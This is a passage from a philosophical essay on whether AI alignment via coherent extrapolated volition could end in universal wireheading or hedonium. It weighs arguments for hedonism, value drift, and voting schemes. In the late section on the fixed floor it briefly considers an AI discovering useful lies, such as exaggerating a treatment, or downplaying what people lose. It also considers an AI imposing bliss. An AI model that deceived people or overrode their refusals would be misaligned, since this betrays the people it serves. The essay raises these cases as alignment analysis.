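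It is a good answer to the heroin case and to any bliss that works by craving, but it is less obviously right about liking. Someone may already value enjoying life, yet be unable to judge an enjoyment properly by that value if the AI cannot accurately convey how great it is. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he did not know how an extrapolated volition could have values about conscious experiences without being conscious itself. He also wanted the AI's model of possible lives to be abstract, so that it would not create real people by simulating them in full detail. The AI would then have a moral reason to avoid creating the live experience, even if it would make the adviser better informed.

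Even if the designers chose one method, they would have to decide when to apply it. A commenter on Sotala's post objected that who you would become with more knowledge depends heavily on the order in which you learn things and the associations you form. An extrapolated self that thought for a century about friendship, freedom and achievement before receiving a memory of bliss might regard the memory as an interesting temptation, while one that received the memory first might spend the century working out why nothing else matters. Horne (2022) develops Rosati's objection similarly, arguing that each person has many possible ideal selves who may disagree.

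If the AI treats such disagreement as spread, it will be slow to act on either answer, and nobody will be given an electrode without asking for one. But it will find the disagreement only if it tries several methods and several orders. If the programmers build in only one method and one order, the extrapolated selves may appear to agree about bliss only because they were all informed in the same way.

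## Arguments that could lead extrapolated people to choose bliss

An extrapolated self that had only a description of bliss would still have a very long time to consider the best arguments on both sides. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick is an early example of where such thinking can lead. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes his view that if we define what is good through desire, we have to mean what people would want if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like, rather than what they actually want. This is close to the "knew more" condition in CEV.

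Sidgwick still concluded that only pleasure is ultimately good. He asked readers to consider knowledge, beauty, freedom and virtue apart from their effects on anyone's experience, and judged that on reflection they no longer seem worth having. He also argued that ordinary people praise these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring. If extrapolated selves reasoned as he did, they would stop refusing bliss without anyone altering their brains. One careful thinker's conclusion is little evidence of what billions of people would decide, and Sidgwick's student G. E. Moore considered much the same arguments and rejected hedonism. But Sidgwick's example shows that long reflection can lead to hedonism, and there are several modern arguments that it should.

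### Direct acquaintance with pleasure

In a 2022 essay, Carlsmith set out one of these arguments in order to attack it:

1. People know the value of pleasure in a special way, which they lack for every other candidate value.
2. This special kind of knowledge escapes the usual doubts about whether anyone can know objective values.
3. So people are justified in believing in objective value, but only in the value of pleasure.

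The argument relies on a comparison between pleasure and colour. When you look at a ripe tomato, you could be wrong about the tomato, but it is hard to see how you could be wrong about what your experience of red is like. Defenders say that pleasure's goodness is just as obvious to anyone who feels it. An extrapolated self who accepted this would conclude that nobody has good reason to believe friendship and freedom are valuable.

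Carlsmith replies that the argument depends on confusing feeling good with being good. A nihilist, who thinks nothing is valuable, can agree that pleasure feels good and that nobody is wrong about how it feels, but still ask why anyone ought to promote it. If goodness is a property over and above the natural world, people who look inward find only the feeling. If this extra property belonged to eating bricks instead of pleasure, pleasure would feel exactly as it does now, and people would still believe it was good.

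Goodness might instead be part of the natural world. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette thinks that people get their concept of goodness from how pleasure feels, and that "good" therefore just means that feeling. But her argument then depends on this definition, and people cannot tell by introspection whether the definition is right.

Carlsmith tests the definition with a thought experiment about Phoebe, a physicist who loves her family and research and has signed a notarized refusal to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, kidnaps her and puts her in one. A witness thinks this is wrong, however much pleasure Phoebe now has, because she said no. On Rawlette's view, the witness has mistaken a feeling for a feature of the outside world, much as people think redness is in the tomato. That would be a very strange mistake, since the witness isn't talking about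 how anyone feels.

Lukas Gloor, who also rejects hedonism as an objective morality, separates two claims that "pleasure is good" could express. The modest claim is that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often come to want it. The ambitious claim is that everyone should try to maximize it, so that more is always better and not valuing some pleasure is a mistake. Having an AI maximize pleasure would be justified only if the ambitious claim were true. Introspection might support the modest claim, but it can't establish the ambitious one, because nobody can discover how to act in every part of life by attending to a feeling.

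Yudkowsky (2016), in *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property*, suggests that the brain works out how good something is and passes on only a simple result. People therefore feel that it should be easy to tell an AI to provide high-value happiness and not the worthless kind. This might also explain some of hedonism's appeal, because if goodness feels like one simple quality, pleasure is the obvious candidate for what that quality is. This explanation is speculative, but an extrapolated self who understood its own brain could check whether it is true.

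These replies refute the argument from acquaintance but not hedonism. Carlsmith says there are other interesting arguments for hedonism, and thinks it foolish to scorn the best possible pleasure, which would feel sublime and not like being a rat pressing a lever. A person could reject every step of the argument from acquaintance and still be tempted by this description of pleasure.

### Discrediting the other values

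The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, combines introspection with an attack on everything else people value. His Reliability Argument has three premises:

1. A process for forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are true. If 954 out of 1,000 are true, its reliability is 95.4%.
2. Introspection about experience is reliable, and it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
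3. No other process is reliable in producing moral beliefs, unless someone first supplies it with true ones.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. To support the second premise, he compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. People had found the telescope accurate about distant things on Earth, so they had reason to trust it about Jupiter's moons. Introspection is similarly accurate about whether a sound seems loud, so he thinks we should trust it about whether pleasure is good.

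To support the third premise, Sinhababu points out that cultures have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible. At least one side must be wrong, so whatever produces most moral beliefs must produce many false ones. He adds that evolution selected ways of thinking that helped people survive and reproduce, and he sees no reason why those should also lead people to moral truths.

Carlsmith's objection applies to the comparison with loudness, because that a sound seems loud is a fact about the experience, but that people ought to promote pleasure is not. Not everyone who introspects concludes that pleasure is good, either. And if the attack on other values succeeds, it only removes the evidence for them and doesn't provide evidence against them. Getting from "pleasure is good" to "only pleasure is good" takes philosophical argument, a process that also produces a lot of disagreement.

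Sinhababu's second argument, from universality, starts from the claim that a good event is one that should please every possible being with moral feelings. He takes "should" to mean that the feeling would be accurate, as seeing a triangle is accurate when a triangle is there. Different beings take pleasure in different things, so he looks for something that pleasure could represent accurately for all of them, and concludes that it is pleasure itself. A feeling of pleasure resembles its object when the object is pleasure, as a quotation resembles the words it repeats. But a mother's hope that her daughter will recover is about the recovery. It is hard to believe that her hope would be more accurate if it were about pleasure, just because hope and pleasure feel alike.

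Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, use an example to explain how the appeal to evolution works. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to beliefs that natural selection gave us.

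Some of these arguments count against all values, and others against only a few. According to Dale and Saad, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer hold that evolution gives us reason to doubt egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Someone who lost their special concern for themselves and their family for this reason, and who already thought pleasure was good, would be close to wanting the most pleasure for everyone.

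Dale and Saad show that CEV can't ignore all this, even though it follows what people want and does not need their wants to track any independent truth. People might want the AI to take the origins of their values into account, and full information would include those origins. In one of their examples, a person believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief on reflection after learning where it came from. Even if morality depends on people's attitudes, that would count against the belief. The same could happen to the belief that friendships have to be real.

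Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to give up prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts. The AI might go too far and also stop valuing friends and family, since that value comes partly from the same instincts. An extrapolated self could make the same mistake about friendship, and nobody would be there to correct it.

However, as with Silverstein's argument, evolution also explains why people like pleasure. Hedonists usually answer that debunking doesn't apply to pleasure because people know directly that it is good, so the argument from evolution depends on the argument from acquaintance. If Carlsmith is right about acquaintance, debunking casts doubt on the value of pleasure along with everything else, and gives no reason to choose bliss over friendship.

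Even a convincing debunking argument would directly change only what people believe about value. Phoebe could come to think that no objective fact makes her real family matter, but still want to go home to them. Such an argument may more easily overturn people's refusal of bliss for the whole world. Inglis's participants were judging whether a future of pure pleasure would be good, and if their answer rests on a moral belief, an argument against that belief could change it.

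Dale and Saad recommend that AIs err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but not from adopting a goal that destroys the whole future. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. As a test, someone could show its members invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad, then offer the parliament a slightly larger budget in exchange for killing one person. A parliament that needed consensus would pass the test if even one member refused. The same caution would make sense if extrapolated people had just been persuaded to choose bliss.

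### Pearce's gradients and a demand for reasons

Other advocates of engineered pleasure rely less on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and how anyone could know them. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. His premises are that suffering is bad and that pain is not the only possible way to warn an animal of danger. If a slight drop from a very high level of well-being could warn the animal equally well, there would be no reason to keep pain once technology could replace it.

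Pearce wants life to have gradients of bliss. People would still feel better at some times than at others, and would use the difference to decide what to do, but they would always feel wonderful by present standards. They could keep their friends, their work and their contact with the real world. Many extrapolated selves might well agree to this, and Sotala's main objection, which was to a life of doing nothing, would not apply.

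But gradients of bliss differ from pleasure maximization, because a person who always felt the greatest possible pleasure would have no gradient left to guide them. If extrapolated people chose Pearce's future, they would accept far more pleasure but still refuse the warehouse of electrodes. Carlsmith also mentions Pearce's view that ordinary digital computers cannot be conscious, because they cannot solve the "binding problem" of combining separate pieces of processing into a single experience. If that is right, an AI that filled the universe with hedonium running on such computers would produce no pleasure. Even extrapolated selves who were committed hedonists would need to settle this question before asking for such hedonium.

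In 2011 a LessWrong contributor put the burden of proof on people who refuse an extreme form of wireheading, in which all the brain's reward circuits run at once. The contributor had collected every argument against it that they could find, and judged that most begged the question and the rest relied on intuitions they didn't share. They could not tell what other people meant by "valuing" something apart from the feelings it brings, or how anyone would notice being wrong about valuing something in that way. If they got something they had wanted and felt no reward, they would conclude that they had predicted badly, not that they valued the thing for its own sake.

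One reply used the example of an AI that wants paperclips and could edit its own records to show an enormous number of them. The AI would judge that option by its current picture of the world, in which editing the records makes no new paperclips, so it would not edit them. It cares about paperclips, not its estimate of how many there are. People can care about their children in the same way, even though they learn how their children are doing only through their own minds.

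This answers the objection that it makes no sense to care about anything except feelings. It does not give the contributor a reason to start caring about other things, and there may be no such reason. But "only feelings matter" is no better as a default, since other people who felt that nothing mattered could settle on a different value. The most natural reading of the exchange is that people differ. At least one thoughtful person already wants nothing that wireheading would take away, and more reflection would not necessarily lead them to agree with the majority.

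### Simple futures from complex values

Extrapolated people might keep all their values and still produce a universe made mostly of pleasure. Wei Dai has warned against assuming that complex values must lead to a complex outcome, even though Yudkowsky's long list of human drives makes a simple one seem unlikely. Wei Dai imagined an alien with every human value and one more, an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with matter in constant ecstasy. The alien behaves much like a person as long as it cannot fulfill this wish, but if it passes all its values to a superintelligence, the future will be very simple.

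Humans may not need the extra wish. Most of the things they want run out, in the sense that another galaxy would not improve anyone's friendships. If only a few of their values keep growing with resources, those few will decide what happens to most of the universe. The point can be put as a sum:

U = min(f, F) + min(k, K) + εp

Here *f*, *k* and *p* are the resources spent on friendship, knowledge and pleasure. Friendship stops improving once it has *F* units and knowledge once it has *K*, but pleasure keeps improving at a small rate *ε*. If *ε* is less than 1, however small, the best plan is to spend *F* on friendship, *K* on knowledge and everything else on pleasure. If the resources were a hundred billion galaxies, nearly all of them would go to pleasure.

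In this future, though, people live full lives, and nobody has an electrode unless they want one. The hedonium lies far beyond the places they care about. Someone who objects only to losing their own life and friends would have no complaint, but someone who thinks a universe of featureless ecstasy is a waste would object strongly. The sum leaves out that objection, because it gives no negative weight to hedonium and no value to leaving space empty or filling it with new civilizations. Wei Dai's argument therefore does not predict hedonium, but it does show that having many values is not enough to rule it out, since the result depends on which of those values people would never have enough of.

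### Approving one step at a time

People might also arrive at bliss without hearing a good argument for it. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013) describes how his own extrapolation might go wrong. He would like to be more altruistic, so his next self is more altruistic. That self makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals. Later selves see no clear line between humans and animals, then between animals and other living things, and then between living things and beautiful objects. The sixth decides to value everything. The seventh is upset that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he sets out to end all life and preserve what remains in stasis.

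Armstrong imagines a series of selves in which each approves of the next, but the original would be horrified by the last. He doesn't think the final self's values count as his just because that self started out as him. He points out that torture could probably make him accept any values, and that nobody would say this made them his. He wants his initial values to take priority whenever the conflict is large.

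A similar series could end in bliss. Fred already wishes he were free of hatred, and his extrapolation might continue like this:

1. Fred loses his hatred, as he wished. He notices that dread and grief also make him treat people badly, and wants them to hurt less.
2. Now rarely upset, he sees that his good moods still depend on luck, such as whether his friends visit. He wants to be content whatever happens.
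3. Now always content, he doesn't miss his friends when they are away. He learns that evolution made his ancestors want friends because they needed allies, and decides that he can do without the wish.
4. With little left to want except feeling well, he can think of no reason to stop short of the strongest pleasure possible.
5. In permanent bliss, he wants nothing to change.

Fred, like most people, would gladly accept the early changes. The problem begins when he becomes content whatever happens, because he then loses the feeling that would have made him understand what losing his friends meant. After that, he doesn't resist even a weak argument about evolution. An AI that checked only whether each version of Fred agreed to the next change would find that every version did.

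Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought that greater intelligence would prevent this. One noticed that the fifth self in the post decides to value "all worthwhile things", which is circular, and expected a smarter self to spot the mistake. Fred's series has no mistake that obvious. He never stops applying the ordinary reasons people give for wanting to be calmer or less dependent on others.

Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he would show the AI the whole series as an example of what CEV should not do. He then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Other readers blamed different steps, including the first and the last. One proposed a debate between the original self and the final one, in which the final values count only if the final self convinces the original. Another asked how the AI would tell conviction from hypnosis or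 clever manipulation. A debate would also be difficult in Fred's case, because a Fred who wants nothing to change has no motive to argue.

A simpler suggestion was to let people's values move only two or three steps from where they are now, and allow the extrapolated person to loosen the limit later. That would leave Fred calmer but still fond of his friends, as long as the AI could not pack several changes into one step. But a strict limit would also keep people's worst values from improving, and the commenter admitted that it would leave committed racists with their racism.

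Armstrong proposed judging the extrapolation process by where different people end up. If ten trillion sets of starting values led to only a thousand end points, he would conclude that the process was flawed and that it, rather than the starting values, determined the result. Another reader doubted this, since there may be fewer good answers than starting points. Armstrong's suspicion seems justified for bliss, though, because a person in bliss has no motive to leave. Bliss would therefore be an end point for anyone who reached it, whatever they valued before. If many extrapolated selves finished there, this would be only weak evidence that bliss was good.

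### When extrapolated people endorse bliss

If extrapolated people still choose bliss after the AI rules out rewiring, drift and weak arguments, that would not obviously be a failure. Gloor, who rejects hedonism, argued for accepting such verdicts in a comment on Armstrong's post. He compared objecting to them with an eighteenth-century white man's refusal to give rights to black people because the same reasons would also justify giving rights to women. The man's horror at that conclusion is no evidence against the argument, because he has a false picture of the world.

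Gloor agreed that if an AI produced Armstrong's series, something would almost certainly have gone wrong, but he thought so because the reasoning in the steps was bad, not because the ending looked strange. He would not give the original person a vote on the result until they had gone through all the arguments. He added that every theory of population ethics he knew of had very counterintuitive implications, and another commenter replied that philosophers have proved this is unavoidable. If every consistent view has implications that are hard to accept, then finding universal bliss hard to accept does not show that it is wrong.

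A veto would also cost everyone an enormous amount of happiness if their refusal of bliss were a mistake.

But a person's present refusal of bliss is also evidence. Racists and abolitionists lived in the same world and could argue about it. Racists who changed their minds could still explain what they had learned and care about the people around them. A version of Fred who has stopped caring about his friends has lost something as well as learned something. People could also wait and choose bliss later, but they could not change their minds after choosing it.

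Yudkowsky has said that a CEV "has no moral authority". On that view, if extrapolated people chose bliss, their choice would not make bliss right, and living people would have no duty to follow it. CEV would at most be a good way of finding out what to do, and living people would still need a reason to trust it.

Philosophers disagree about whether any such reason exists. David Enoch argued in a 2005 article that people who define value through desire have no good reason to prefer idealized desires to actual ones. He compares idealizing to putting a fresh battery in a watch, which makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch could get wrong. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, the battery would not matter. Similarly, improving people's desires makes sense if what is good is independent of them, but then desires do not decide what is good. If desires do decide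 it, Enoch asks why people should not follow the ones they already have.

Enoch also rejects the answer that idealized desires give more plausible results, because the theorist is then adjusting the procedure to reach a conclusion they have already chosen. The same objection would apply to CEV if programmers kept changing the extrapolation until it rejected bliss, since they would be relying on their own rejection of it.

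Sobel replies that idealizing has a purpose of its own. Someone who wants a thing only because they have a false picture of it does not, in a sense, want the thing as it is. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, loses nothing of themselves by learning this. Visitors who ask local people to recommend a restaurant still feel that the wishes they form on that advice are their own. A careful tester can find out which flavour a person likes best without choosing the answer in advance, by cleansing the person's palate between samples so that each one tastes as it really does.

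The reply is persuasive for the "knew more" part of CEV, and it explains why someone who has misunderstood bliss should think again. It gives much less support to changes in what a person cares about, since making Fred content no matter what happens does not give him a more accurate picture of friendship. On Sobel's reasoning, a wish for bliss has a good claim to authority if it comes from understanding bliss better, but little if it comes from a series of changes to Fred's character. Sobel also defends idealized desires only as an account of what is good for the person who has them. That would give Phoebe's informed wishes authority over her own life, but would not give Allan's wishes any authority over it.

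Someone who treats CEV as a tool can accept Enoch's comparison with the watch. They would then treat a verdict for universal bliss like a watch that shows noon when the sky is dark. The watch might be right, since an eclipse can darken the sky at noon, but they would check it first. A veto by present people, such as Yudkowsky's Last Judge, would give them time to check the verdict.

### Limits on what the verdict can require

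In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes limiting CEV to morally permissible actions. Among those, the AI would take the one humanity would prefer under CEV. If there were no objective moral facts, or if people were deeply confused about what "permissible" means, the AI would shut itself down.

Whether Bostrom's proposal would let an AI maximize bliss depends on which moral theory is true. If it is wrong to override a person's considered refusal, the AI could not put Phoebe in a machine even if extrapolated humanity wanted her there. But if only the act that produces the most pleasure is permissible, the AI would have to make hedonium regardless of what extrapolated humanity wanted. The proposal is therefore safer than telling an AI to do whatever is morally best only if morality permits doing less than the best.

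Bostrom considers the case in which morality demands hedonium. He suggests turning nearly all of the universe into it but keeping perhaps our own galaxy, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. He says he would be inclined to prefer this even if it were not strictly permissible, and accepts that it means not always putting morality first. People in Bostrom's case would be making a concession to a moral theory they may not like. Wei Dai's argument leads to a similar future, but there people use the distant galaxies for pleasure because nothing else they want needs the space.

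The fixed floor in *Position* limits extrapolated wishes without relying on a complete moral theory. It restricts how the AI may solve a person's problem, so the AI may not be less honest to get a better result. *Position* justifies this by arguing that an AI trained only on results would discover useful lies. For instance, exaggerating how well a treatment works can lead patients to stick to it. An AI convinced that bliss was best for people would have the same reason to play down what they would lose, but the floor forbids this.

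The floor offers less protection against an AI that is open about its plans. *Position* describes the rule of law as rules that apply predictably and to everybody, and a published law requiring an electrode for every citizen could meet that description. The paper does not require an AI to carry out every lawful request, and it discusses unjust laws separately. But honesty and predictable rules alone would not prevent forced bliss if extrapolated people had openly voted for it.

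Neither proposal seems to exclude voluntary bliss. *Position* lets people make trade-offs that no external standard can settle, provided the AI stays within its constraints, and how much else in life to give up for pleasure looks like one of these. So if someone asked for the electrode, an AI could describe it accurately, check that it was legal, and provide it. Bostrom's AI could do the same if extrapolated humanity wanted people to have that choice, unless morality forbids helping someone give up everything else in life.

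## What follows if extrapolated wishes do not agree

Extrapolated people might never agree on whether to accept or reject bliss. Fred's extrapolation might give different results depending on what he learns first. Fred and his neighbour might each reach a settled view, but opposite ones. Or Fred might have contradictory wishes that give no single answer. In the first two cases, an AI has a reason to leave both of them alone. In the third, it may look for a tie-breaker, and an obvious one is how much Fred would enjoy each option.

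### Why wishes might agree

Yudkowsky said that CEV would not force people's wishes to cohere, but that they might cohere anyway. He argued that many disagreements come from different guesses about the facts and would disappear if everyone knew more. Others come from poor thinking about a shared problem, or from impulses that people would rather not have.

He also thought that kind wishes have an advantage over hostile ones. In his examples, the hatreds between Israelis and Palestinians cancel out, as do those between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up like the photons in a laser. If he is right, a little goodwill spread across humanity could count for more than a lot of hatred aimed at different groups. But goodwill doesn't settle what doing well consists of, and Allan wished Phoebe only good when he put her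 in an experience machine.

Agreement does not have to be complete, or even precisely known. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that assigns 99% probability to between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people supporting some proposal, though it could not predict any one person's view as reliably. He guessed that people would be more likely to agree where the need was more obvious. Most people would see an obvious need to stop a machine that was turning them into paperclips, but probably not to make bliss compulsory or to ban voluntary bliss.

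Yudkowsky admitted that humanity may not want anything coherent, and he counted this as a possible result of running CEV. According to Arbital, however, if an AI reported that people have no coherent wish to avoid becoming paperclips, the programmers should suspect that they had defined volition badly. There must be some way to help a large group of people, on this view, since one could at least give the starving ones a pizza they like.

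Commenters dispute how much agreement Yudkowsky expected. One read his later essays on ethics as assuming that nearly all humans, except perhaps psychopaths, would end up with the same values. Another correctly recalled that the 2004 paper describes a system that checks for agreement and shuts down if there is none.

### The case against convergence

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2011 LessWrong post, compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about cellular automata. With a different upbringing, the same person could have been either. The post concludes that nobody has a set of values they "really" want, and that learning changes people's goals as well as helping them reach the ones they have. For example, someone who studies rationality to become a better hunter may end up wanting to abolish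 poverty in a country they had never heard of.

A commenter replied that if wishes depend on many circumstances, the AI's problem is harder but can still be solved, since the AI could look for the general principles that a person would want to apply across those circumstances. That seems a fair answer as long as the principles don't also vary with upbringing.

Another commenter suggested designing a utopia for dogs. Humans could easily fill it with bliss and remove the dogs' interest in dominating one another, and the dogs would not complain. The commenter thought there were probably endless futures in which humans would be just as content, and doubted that CEV should pick one. Someone replied that not complaining about a future afterwards is different from willingly choosing it. This is also the main objection to asking people about bliss once they are in it.

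Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) argues that people with similar values in everyday life may want very different things once they have enormous power. It borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander, who likened ordinary moral choices to the stretch of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network where all the lines run together before splitting toward opposite sides of the map. For example, classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, agree on most practical matters with negative utilitarians, who want mainly to prevent suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

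Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with living in an experience machine, or with repeating one perfect experience forever. Yudkowsky thinks the future would lose nearly all its value either way. Reflection might change the friends' minds or Yudkowsky's, but Carlsmith calls the assumption that they would converge "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended".

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought, explains why present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement. People with different aims may want similar things now but very different things once they can pursue those aims much further. For example, a hedonist and someone who thinks well-being means getting what you want both favour good health today, because it serves both aims. Once a superintelligence has made health easy to provide, they will turn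 to their final aims. A life increasingly optimized for pleasure might then resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Extrapolated selves might have less reason to conform, although the condition that they "had grown up farther together" would bring back some of the pressure.

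Many people might also refuse to let the AI question their deepest beliefs. Forethought compares them to politicians, who choose advisers with the same worldview and ask them how to carry it out. CEV lets people limit how the AI extrapolates them, so a devout person could permit only the reflection their faith allows. That might protect their refusal of bliss from hedonist arguments, but it would preserve their disagreements with everyone else.

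The best reply may be one that a reader made to Carlsmith, that people do not need to want the same things if each of them also wants the others to get what they want. Many friendships and some successful countries work this way. The reply works less well for hedonists who care about other people's pleasure but not their wishes. Such a hedonist could ignore everything Phoebe says and still think he was respecting her interests.

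Moorhouse and MacAskill argue convincingly that extrapolated people would not agree on the details of the best possible future. But the agreement premise requires only that they reject one proposal, maximizing pleasure, and people who want different futures could still all reject it. However, some people would favor maximizing pleasure, whereas practically nobody would favor maximizing paperclips.

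### One person, several endpoints

Carlsmith's earlier essay on idealized values raises the same doubt about a single person. He imagines a novel, free of lies and logical errors, that reliably turns altruists into egoists. If you are an altruist and learn that it would work on you, reading it looks more like brainwashing, even though you would afterwards think it had opened your eyes. It is unclear whether a better-informed version of you should have read it.

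Yudkowsky expected something like this. He wrote that versions of Fred whose lives had diverged by chance would probably design different AIs. Asking what sort of person Fred wishes he were could make his extrapolated wishes harder to predict, because one undecided question about his character may affect millions of later choices. It could also make them easier to predict. For example, Fred may be torn between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City, but if he were nicer he might reliably move to Australia.

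Suppose the AI extrapolates Fred a thousand times, varying what he learns first, and he accepts permanent bliss in 450 runs and refuses it in 550. Under CEV, the AI should keep Fred's options open rather than follow the majority of runs. In practice that favours refusal, because Fred can still get an electrode later if he goes without one now.

The AI cannot keep everyone's options open in the same way when the uncertainty is about CEV itself. Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. He wasn't much troubled by this, provided that each led to a nice place to live. He wrote that small accidents have large effects anyway, and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the future. That attitude is sensible if all the outcomes are tolerable, but less so if one of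 them is universal bliss, since the procedure that led there would also be the best by its own standard.

### Sixty against ten

In Yudkowsky's example, 60% of people mildly favor something and are outweighed by 10% who strongly oppose it, but he gives no formula for weighing strength of preference against numbers. Bostrom's parliament, which is described on Arbital, is one way to make this weighing concrete. Its members have limited influence and use more of it on the questions they care about most.

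In a hypothetical vote, 100 people have 10 points each. Sixty would mildly like everyone to live in permanent bliss, and they spend 1 point each in favor. Ten are appalled and spend 8 each against it. The other thirty have no opinion. The total is 60 points for and 80 against, so the AI does not impose permanent bliss.

The ten opponents win only because the majority's preference is so mild. Even if they used all their points, they would have only 100, and the sixty could beat them by using more than about 1.7 points each. Sixty convinced hedonists would use all their points and win 600 to 100. The opponents could lose even to the mild majority if the AI halved their weight because their reasons contradicted each other, which would cut their 80 points to 40. Yudkowsky wrote that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. If the AI therefore counted opposing points double,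 the opponents would be back at 80 and bliss would fail again. But they could not rely on this, because Yudkowsky later made his rules about influence optional.

Now suppose that sixty people mildly want to forbid permanent bliss, even for volunteers, while ten strongly want it for themselves. By the same calculation, the ban fails. If extrapolated people disagree in this way, each person can choose whether to enter bliss, which many people would consider a good result.

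A stalemate restrains only the AI, though. If the AI does nothing because people disagree, it also does nothing when Allan kidnaps Phoebe. To protect those who refuse bliss, the AI only needs people to agree that nobody may force it on anyone else, even if they disagree about whether bliss is bad. People who want bliss, people who refuse it and people who can't decide could all support that rule, and Allan would be one of the few to object. This is much easier to agree on than a shared view of the good life.

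### Whether pleasure survives when other values cancel

Yudkowsky's comparison with a laser also suggests how disagreement could lead to bliss. Wishes that point the same way add up, and nearly everyone wishes to feel good. Suppose one person wants the whole world to be devout, another wants it secular, and a third wants it left wild. Each gives 8 points to their own ideal and 2 to pleasant feelings, and opposes the other two ideals as strongly as they support their own. Every ideal then has 8 points for it and 16 against. Pleasure has 6 points for it and none against, so it seems to win even though nobody cares about it most.

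The effect on the three people depends on how the AI treats their ideals. It could give the ideals no weight and pursue only pleasure, and so sacrifice all three for a slightly better feeling. Or it could leave those matters to the people concerned. Arbital's advice that an AI should ignore disagreements about pizza means that the AI should let people eat what they like, not that toppings are worthless and the AI may feed everyone through a tube. A programmer could easily confuse the two policies, because "ignore what people disagree about" describes both.

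Even if the AI leaves contested matters alone, the three people's ideals still give it reason not to maximize pleasure. The devout person wants to go on worshipping, the secular person wants to go on arguing, and the third wants to walk in a forest. Their ideals conflict as plans for the whole world, but all three people have a reason to refuse the electrode.

People may also agree about pleasure less than they seem to, because most want it mainly for themselves and those they love. One of Carlsmith's readers imagined a world in which everybody wants tasty food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves. These people could still agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. Similarly, selfish people could agree to build an AI that makes everyone's life pleasant. That agreement would not require hedonium, nor would anyone have to give up the other parts of their life.

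Even committed hedonists might disagree about which pleasure to maximize. Carlsmith suggests that classical utilitarians could split over slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure, which he calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, and that each side could see the other's as little better than paperclips. Forethought adds that they would have to settle which experience is best and what kind of brain or machine produces it most efficiently. There may be an immense range of experiences that nobody has ever had. A majority might therefore favor maximizing pleasure without a majority favoring any particular future. This disagreement would do little to help Phoebe if the factions divided the galaxies among themselves, since none of them would have much use for her.

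The worry about pleasure is most serious if pleasure itself causes people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a view related to the argument from acquaintance, on which having a good experience tends to make people believe that it is good. They see some merit in this view but are not confident in it. They also doubt that shared human nature is enough to make people converge on precise values. If there is wide convergence, they think the cause is more likely to be something about the world that leads humans, aliens and AIs towards the same view, and they suggest the goodness of experience as one possible cause.

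If intense pleasure reliably convinced everyone who felt it that nothing else mattered, extrapolated selves who had felt it would agree on pleasure, even if they were wrong. So pleasure might well be the value people agree on most easily, but that agreement would lead to maximizing pleasure only if the AI disregarded people's other values or informed people in a way that weakened those values.

### A circle of pizza toppings

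A single person can also lack a coherent wish. Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Psychologists can produce such circles by choosing three options so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. No topping satisfies all the person's preferences, but Arbital suggests several ways to help them:

- Offer all three toppings at once and provide whichever one the person picks.
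- Work out how much the person would enjoy each topping, as measured in neurotransmitters, and provide the most enjoyable.
- Let the person choose their own toppings, and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.
- Work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences go in a circle. If the answer varies wildly with how one explains this, use one of the other methods.

People could have circular preferences about bliss. Someone might prefer real life to the experience machine because real friends matter to them, and prefer the machine to an electrode because the machine at least provides the appearance of friends. Yet they might choose the electrode over real life because the difference in pleasure seems so large.

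An AI that measured enjoyment would give this person the electrode. Measuring enjoyment is a reasonable way to choose a pizza topping, since enjoyment is most of what people want from one, but choosing a whole life that way assumes that hedonism is true. Arbital describes a small version of the problem when it says that giving vegetarians pepperoni would be unhelpful, even if they would find it the tastiest topping. Someone with a settled objection to bliss is like the vegetarian, but the person whose preferences go in a circle has no such objection, so what the AI does for them depends on which method the programmers chose.

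Arbital's last suggestion could still lead the AI to maximize pleasure. Extrapolated opinions about bliss are likely to vary greatly depending on how the AI explains it, and when they do, the suggestion allows the AI to fall back on measured enjoyment. Programmers might like this option because it nearly always produces an answer. Letting people choose for themselves and checking for poison would be much safer, although the programmers would still have to decide whether an electrode that nobody ever wants to remove counts as poison.

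### People who want the electrode

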